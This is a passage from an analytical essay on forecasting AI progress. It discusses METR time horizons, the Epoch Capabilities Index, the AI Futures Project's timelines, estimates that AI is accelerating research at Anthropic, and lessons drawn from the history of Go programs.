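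GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes how hard a task GPT-5 could manage, not how long it could work. AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

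As with Go ranks, the forecast depends on which years of the trend one extends. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take 8.6 more doublings, until mid-2030 at the slower rate or the end of 2028 at the faster one. Both calculations leave out compute and assume that whatever has been driving the trend, including fast growth in spending on computers, will continue.

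Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend in January 2026 to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours. She guessed 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been barely above Opus 4.5's or well above what she had expected by the end of the year.

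METR had run out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

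Bostrom's Go forecast was probably too late because he treated narrow professional ranks as if they were as wide as amateur ones. Time horizons have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the usual assumption that equal multiples of task length add equal difficulty held fairly well.

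The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong too.

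### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The idea is close to Elo, with test questions as the opponents. For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, like two players with equal ratings. Fitting all the values together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

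Like Elo, the capabilities index has no natural zero. Its scale is set by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No score corresponds to a human professional, so a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing what level of ability the projected scores represent.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 gives about 146 for June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored about 162.5, which is higher by nearly three years of progress at the slower rate.

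The faster line, fitted with hindsight, comes much closer to Fable 5's score. It starts from the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and rises 14 points a year, so it would have reached about 161 by the day Anthropic released Fable 5. The model scored about 1.5 points higher, which is less than six weeks of progress at that rate and within the score's uncertainty of about three points either way. By a similar measure, AlphaGo was between one and twelve years early.

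Epoch AI had already looked for acceleration in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures, then checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of the measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so it was unclear from the data how fast progress would be from then on. The fourth measure, built from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

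### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used trends of this kind in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Because the scenario contained numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this preliminary figure to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

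The 65% figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Nearly half of them concerned compute, and weighting all the predictions equally gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they were mainly unsure what a given amount of compute would achieve. At 65% of the predicted pace, the final takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it somewhat later because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

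Their later forecasts come from the AI Futures Model, which again models compute explicitly. It projects effective compute forward until there is enough for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon such a system would need, then estimate how much effective compute would produce it. Time horizons are therefore used to estimate the compute required, as the brain was in Cotra's 2020 model.

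This anchors the forecast to an observed trend in AI systems instead of a comparison with biology, but the forecaster still has to choose where the trend ends. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. He had also shortened that doubling time from 5.5 months, which alone would bring the date forward another 15 months if ten doublings remained.

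Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called it a huge weakness that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles (going from 1.5 times normal speed to 2 times is one doubling) and extrapolate that trend. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but the figures come partly from engineers' own impressions.

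### Faster progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

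METR estimated the speed-up on this index at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

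Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this pattern no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are added to the graph. Forecasters had the same difficulty with Go in 2015, when DeepMind's program gained at least seven ranks in about ten months while the published results still showed a stall.

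Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. She treats AI capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, the multipliers have to grow three times as fast for total growth to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra gave a range of two to three times.

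Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Cotra therefore guessed that AI was making each researcher about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported informally.

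Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the rate of progress, compared with the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, writing later that week, thought the company had already crossed it.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72). Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had thought there was an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on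 alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI can automate | Late 2027 |
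| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal reports, so an error in either would shift several of the dates. Yamashita also had a good rate of progress to extrapolate from in 2011, but Go programs stopped gaining on professionals about a year later.

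Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such extrapolations don't match what happens inside the companies. He compared METR time horizons, which he had to infer from the capabilities index, with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's tasks. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, though the inference makes the comparison indirect. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of only 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and at that slower rate the delay keeps getting longer.

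### Algorithmic progress and scale

Effective compute treats hardware and algorithms as separate factors. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, close to the 3.0 that Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast.

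*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines the sources of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In experiments on small models, the main innovations of the period explained less than a factor of ten. From the published literature, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. After allowing for scale, they could account for a factor of about 6,900.

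For someone training a small model, algorithms had therefore improved less than a hundredfold, and much of the larger figure depended on companies spending far more on training. Dividing the credit for AlphaGo raised the same problem, because more than 600 Elo points came from having the new program and the new machines together. If spending slows, a forecast that assumes algorithms will keep improving at the old rate will be too early. A forecast could also be too late, because a new method that looks unimpressive in a small experiment may prove much better at full scale.

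### How far the Go record applies

The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaZero could learn from the results of 21 million games against itself without anyone judging its play. Companies now train language models in a similar way on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated all come from these two fields, and that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. The choice of a research direction is hard to check because it can take a long time to learn whether it was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

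Go is therefore a better guide to the parts of AI research that a computer can score than to AI research as a whole. But much of AI research is programming, so automating only the parts a computer can score could still speed it up a great deal. If METR's finding at Anthropic is right, it suggests that this has begun.

Go also had a clear human standard, because a program could be tested in a match against Ke Jie. METR compares AI with professionals who are new to the project and so take longer than someone who already knows it. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A system can be far ahead of people in one kind of work and behind them in another, so there is no single date when AI reaches human level.

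To forecast when a trend will reach a goal, a forecaster needs to know both the yearly gain and the distance left to the goal. In 2012 a forecaster could see from handicap games that the Go program Zen was about 3.5 stones behind a top professional, and divide that gap by the yearly gain. For general AI, forecasters can measure the yearly gain but not the distance left. *The Fabled Fable 5*, a newsletter post from 2026, expects the trends roughly to hold but says of the point at which general AI arrives, "we really can't tell". Kokotajlo's change from three years to one was a judgement about the distance left, and no test result could have shown which figure was right.

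Another difference could make the dates in trend forecasts too late. No Go program helped to design its successor, but AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, and Cotra thinks the resulting speed-up could compound very quickly. Straight-line extrapolation omits this speed-up. How much it matters depends on whether the extra labour outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the history of Go provides no evidence about that.

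Hanson argues that a jump in one narrow skill is weak evidence about a system that needs many skills, which also limits the comparison with Go. An index that averages over many tests should move more smoothly than the rating of a program that plays one game. Yet the capabilities index began growing more than twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, just as Go programs began gaining stones nearly four times as fast after Monte Carlo tree search. In both cases a new method changed the slope, and the earlier data did not show when that would happen.

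The ring attack on KataGo is another reason to be cautious about the scales themselves. KataGo's rating did not reflect this weakness, because the opponents it was rated against never tried the attack. Likewise, a score on METR's tasks or on the capabilities index measures performance only on the kinds of problem in the tests. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that everyday research contains many problems of other kinds.
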